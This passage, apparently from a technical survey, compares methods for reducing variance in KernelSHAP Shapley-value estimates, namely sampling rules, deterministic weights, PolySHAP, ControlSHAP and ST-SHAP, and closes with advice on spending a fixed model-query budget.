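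Li and colleagues compared the sampling rules in theory, for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP and models whose outputs stay between $-C$ and $C$. To keep the Euclidean error of the whole vector of scores below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following numbers of coalitions are sufficient:

| How the program draws sizes | Sufficient number of coalitions | Multiplier of $\frac{dC^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac2\delta$ for 20 features |
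|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $1/(k(d-k))$ | $\frac{8C^2d\log d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac2\delta$ | 24 |
| Leverage scores, all sizes equal | $\frac{72C^2d\log d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac2\delta$ | 216 |
| In between, $1/\sqrt{k(d-k)}$ | $\frac{4C^2dA}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac2\delta$ | 25 |

In the last row, $A$ stays below 10 however many features there are, so ordinary and leverage-score sampling have the same order of growth. The intermediate rule removes a factor of $\log d$. With 20 features, the bounds for ordinary and intermediate sampling are almost equal, so this makes no practical difference. The intermediate rule's bound is clearly lower only with several hundred features.

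These bounds are consistent with Musco and Witter's guarantee, which applies to the regression version and measures error relative to the best linear fit. They do not prove that leverage scores are nine times worse, because all three numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. The bounds are also very conservative. For 20 features, outputs between −1 and 1, and an error of 0.1 with 95% probability, the ordinary bound requires about 177,000 coalitions. Li and colleagues also discuss a game in which the intermediate rule does worse than leverage scores by a factor of $\sqrt d$. This game falls outside their bounds because its values grow with the number of features. On this evidence, the choice of coalition sizes matters much less than pairing for typical tabular data.

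### Removing chance from the weights

In standard KernelSHAP, a coalition's weight depends on how many times the program happened to draw it. Olsen and Jullum replace this count with its expected value, given that the coalition appeared at least once. For $L$ independent draws and a coalition with probability $p$ per draw, the weight is

$$\frac{Lp}{1-(1-p)^L}$$

With 100 draws and $p=0.01$, every sampled coalition of that size gets a weight of about 1.58, whether it was drawn once or three times. Paired sampling uses a version of the formula that counts draws of either member of a pair.

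They tested the method on simulated data for which they could calculate the exact Shapley values. In one test, they explained 1,000 predictions from a gradient-boosted model with ten features and several strong interactions, and repeated each sampling method 500 times. Across their experiments, the best version, which also pairs the coalitions that the SHAP library leaves unpaired, reached the same accuracy as the library with 5% to 50% fewer evaluations of $v$.

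The new weights require no extra model queries, only a little arithmetic. They help less when the sample covers a tiny fraction of all coalitions, because few coalitions then appear more than once and almost all the weights are close to 1 under either method. The selection of coalitions remains random, so repeated runs still differ.

### Adding interaction terms to the regression

KernelSHAP fits a sum of single-feature scores to $v$, and its sampling error comes from whatever that sum misses. Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the mismatch by adding terms for interactions. Their method, PolySHAP, gives each chosen group $T$ of features a coefficient $\beta_T$, which counts only if all of them are present. It then divides each coefficient equally within its group:

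$$\hat\phi_i=\hat\beta_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\hat\beta_T}{|T|}$$

In the three-feature game, a regression with a term for features 1 and 2 together fits $v$ perfectly. That term's coefficient is 1 and the single-feature coefficients are 0. Dividing the 1 equally between features 1 and 2 gives the Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with this sampling, PolySHAP with every two-feature term returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as ordinary KernelSHAP, provided the sample determines all the coefficients. The result holds for all games, including those with higher-order interactions.

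The split into odd and even parts explains why. With paired data, the regression fits the two parts separately, and only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Two-feature terms make the even part more flexible but add nothing to the odd part that single-feature terms don't already provide. The same reasoning explains another of the paper's findings, that with pairing, adding four-feature terms to a model with three-feature terms changes nothing. The paper bases this finding on experiments and does not prove it.

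Paired KernelSHAP therefore gets the benefit of all two-feature terms without estimating them. With 20 features, it needs at least 38 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, while the regression with two-feature terms needs at least 380.

Improving on paired KernelSHAP requires three-feature terms, whose number grows quickly, from 1,140 with 20 features to 34,220 with 60. With 20 features, these terms bring the regression to 1,350 coefficients. The regression then needs at least 2,318 paired coalitions for a unique fit, because both members of a pair give the same information about the odd part.

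Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 inputs per game with budgets of up to 20,000 coalitions. With paired sampling, three-feature terms gave the lowest error on five tabular datasets, including housing, census income and cancer data. Using only half of the three-feature terms also helped substantially when the budget was limited. With 60 features or more, the budget allowed only a few of these terms, and the gains were modest.

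The main competing method approximates $v$ with an ensemble of decision trees and corrects the remaining error by sampling. It performed about as well overall but did poorly on one of the synthetic games. It had an advantage on the tabular models because they were themselves made of trees.

PolySHAP also takes time to solve its regression, and this time grows with the number of coalitions times the square of the number of coefficients. It is usually short compared with the time spent on model queries, but it can make up most of the running time when the model is very fast.

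### Correcting the estimate with a simpler model

A control variate is a second quantity whose exact value is known and whose estimate tends to err in the same direction as the one of interest. Goldwasser and Hooker use the Shapley values of a simple approximation to the model. Their method, ControlSHAP, estimates both sets of values from the same coalitions and computes

$$\tilde\phi_i=\hat\phi_i^{\text{model}}-\alpha\left(\hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}}-\phi_i^{\text{approx}}\right)$$

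Suppose a feature's sampled score in the approximation is 0.36 and its exact score there is 0.30, an overestimate of 0.06. If the same sample gives a score of 0.25 in the real model and $\alpha=1$, the corrected score is $0.25-0.06=0.19$. The $\alpha$ that minimizes the variance is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the approximation's estimate. It reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimates. The reduction is 81% at a correlation of 0.9 but only 25% at 0.5.

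When background data fills in the absent features, the approximation is a second-order Taylor expansion around the explained input. It uses the model's gradient and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Goldwasser and Hooker derive a formula for the expansion's exact Shapley values. They tested the method with 1,000 coalitions on 40 inputs from each of five datasets, making 50 estimates per input. In the table of KernelSHAP results, the first figure is the reduction in variance for the five highest-scoring features, and the second is the reduction in rank changes between runs.

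| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 84%, 43% | 25%, 8% | 4%, 3% |
| Breast-cancer subtypes | 87%, 54% | 86%, 55% | 14%, 6% |
| Census income | 3%, 2% | −1%, 1% | 7%, 4% |
| German credit | 94%, 67% | 80%, 45% | 14%, 6% |
| Simulated data | 24%, 17% | 22%, 15% | 37%, 19% |

The best result, a 94% reduction, is equivalent to sampling about 17 times as many coalitions, while the worst result gives no benefit. Smooth models benefit most because a Taylor expansion approximates them better. A random forest has no useful derivatives, so Goldwasser and Hooker used estimates based on the change in output over large steps. With 20 features, this takes at least 231 extra model runs, which is few compared with the 100,000 needed for 1,000 coalitions and 100 background rows. A user can estimate $\rho$ from the sample, and Goldwasser and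 Hooker found that this estimate predicted the actual reduction well.

Goldwasser and Hooker suggest combining ControlSHAP with paired sampling for a further benefit, but the two methods overlap. A second-order expansion has no interactions among more than two features, so if every coalition uses the same background rows, paired sampling already estimates the expansion's Shapley values exactly and ControlSHAP's correction is zero. ControlSHAP can still help when each $v(S)$ is noisy because the program draws new background rows for every coalition, as it did in these experiments.

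A constant is a simple control variate, with Shapley values of zero. Li and colleagues' Adalina algorithm subtracts the running average of the model's outputs from each value and needs little memory even with thousands of features. On decision-tree ensembles, however, a version of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtracts an amount proportional to the coalition's size sometimes estimated Shapley values much more accurately than Adalina.

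*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that one formula gives the main part of the error for most of these estimators. The formula depends on the probability of drawing each coalition and on a function that approximates $v$. For KernelSHAP that function is a sum of single-feature scores, and for PolySHAP it is a polynomial. The paper's method, EASE, uses a pilot sample to fit a first version of the function and choose the probabilities. It then draws new coalitions for the estimate and uses them to choose the final function by minimising the estimated error. In the paper's tests, EASE had a lower error than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

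### Identical scores from complete layers

ST-SHAP, the method that Kelodjou and colleagues propose, reduces variation by choosing fewer coalitions at random. It treats all the coalitions with a given number of features present or absent as a layer, includes every whole layer that fits in the budget, and then samples only from the next. The SHAP library, by contrast, can start sampling at random while the budget still has room for another whole layer.

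With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, ST-SHAP enumerates 1,150 and draws the other 50 at random from layer 4, while the library enumerates 240. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP chooses no coalitions at random.

Kelodjou and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with 12 to 57 features and four types of model, explaining ten inputs 20 times each and keeping four features per explanation. The Jaccard similarity was always 1.0 at budgets that completed a layer, which were 26, 182 and 754 for the 13-feature Boston housing data. At budgets between complete layers, ST-SHAP was generally more stable than the library on the dry-bean data, but on the housing data it was more stable mainly when a layer was nearly complete or just completed. With 57 features, completing the first three layers takes 61,826 coalitions, so only the first two are practical.

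Olsen and Jullum tried a similar rule and measured accuracy instead of repeatability. The rule gave good results when the budget exactly completed a layer but erratic results otherwise, so they rejected it as unreliable.

The cheapest version of ST-SHAP uses layer 1 alone, which has only $2d$ coalitions. Kelodjou and colleagues derive its scores. For each feature, take the average of its marginal contribution when it joins first and when it joins last:

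$$a_i=\frac{v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)+v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})}{2}$$

Then add the same amount to every feature so that the scores have the right total:

$$\hat\phi_i=a_i+\frac1d\Bigl(v(D)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in D}a_j\Bigr)$$

Layer 1 consists of complementary pairs, so these scores are exact if no more than two features interact at a time. With larger interactions, they can be wrong in every run. Suppose a model has four features and approves an applicant only if the first three are all present. The exact Shapley values are (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0), but layer 1 gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125). Every run gives the fourth feature a negative score, which implies that it counted against the applicant even though the model ignores it.

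Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 scores with exact SHAP values on five datasets. The table shows the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings, followed by the average $R^2$ between the two sets of scores. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the layer-1 scores are no closer to the exact values than giving every feature the same score.

| Dataset | Support-vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
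|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.99 |
| Movies | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.99 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Census income | 0.70, 1.00 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.41 |
| Dry beans | 0.86, −0.07 | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.84, 0.75 |
| Credit-card default | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.64, 0.02 | 0.79, 0.81 |

All 15 combinations have perfectly repeatable scores, so a stability measure would give them all the same rating. Their accuracy ranges from almost perfect on the housing data to worse than a uniform score for the support-vector machine on dry beans. The median $R^2$ for that last combination was 0.51, so some very poor explanations pulled the average down. The credit-card figures come from only ten inputs.

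The paper describes the layer-1 rankings as almost the same as the exact ones. That is true for the housing data, but a Kendall correlation of 0.64 means that 18% of feature pairs are in the wrong order. For the support-vector machine on census data, an $R^2$ of 1.00 with a correlation of 0.70 suggests that the large scores were right and the small ones were in the wrong order.

The paper's main check of ST-SHAP's quality measured how well the surrogate reproduced the model's outputs on the same coalitions used to fit it, so it would not reveal these errors. On the dry-bean data, this measure fell as the budget grew because the larger samples were more varied and harder to fit. Comparing the scores from layer 1 alone with those from layers 1 and 2 together is more informative. If the scores change noticeably, interactions among three or more features matter and layer 1 is not enough.

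### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose an analyst can afford 200,000 model runs to explain one prediction from a model with 20 features. A sensible order of decisions is:

1. **Look for an exact method.** For a tree ensemble, use TreeSHAP with background rows. If some features always belong together, such as the columns that encode one category, treat them as one feature. Twenty columns may then become ten features, with 1,024 coalitions and room for 195 background rows in an exact calculation.

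2. **Use pairs from the start.** Check that the software evaluates complements, or runs each feature order in both directions.

3. **Find out which sample causes the error.** Spend a small part of the budget on reruns that change only the coalitions, and then on reruns that change only the background rows. If the model has few interactions beyond pairs of features, 40 coalitions may be enough, which leaves room for 5,000 background rows. If the coalitions cause most of the variation, 2,000 coalitions with 100 rows will be better, and compressing the background data can make those rows more representative.

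4. **Take the free improvements.** Deterministic weights need no extra model runs. A control variate is worth trying on a smooth model if the program draws new background rows for each coalition.

5. **Add three-feature terms if paired runs still disagree.** All 1,140 would need more than 2,000 coalitions here, but half of them would need about 1,180.

6. **Keep complete layers for cases that require identical output.** Layers 1 and 2 take 420 coalitions with 20 features. Before relying on them, compare their scores with those from a much larger sample on a few dozen typical inputs.

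If the analyst has many predictions to explain, a stopping rule can use fewer model queries on those whose scores settle quickly and leave more for those whose scores are still uncertain.
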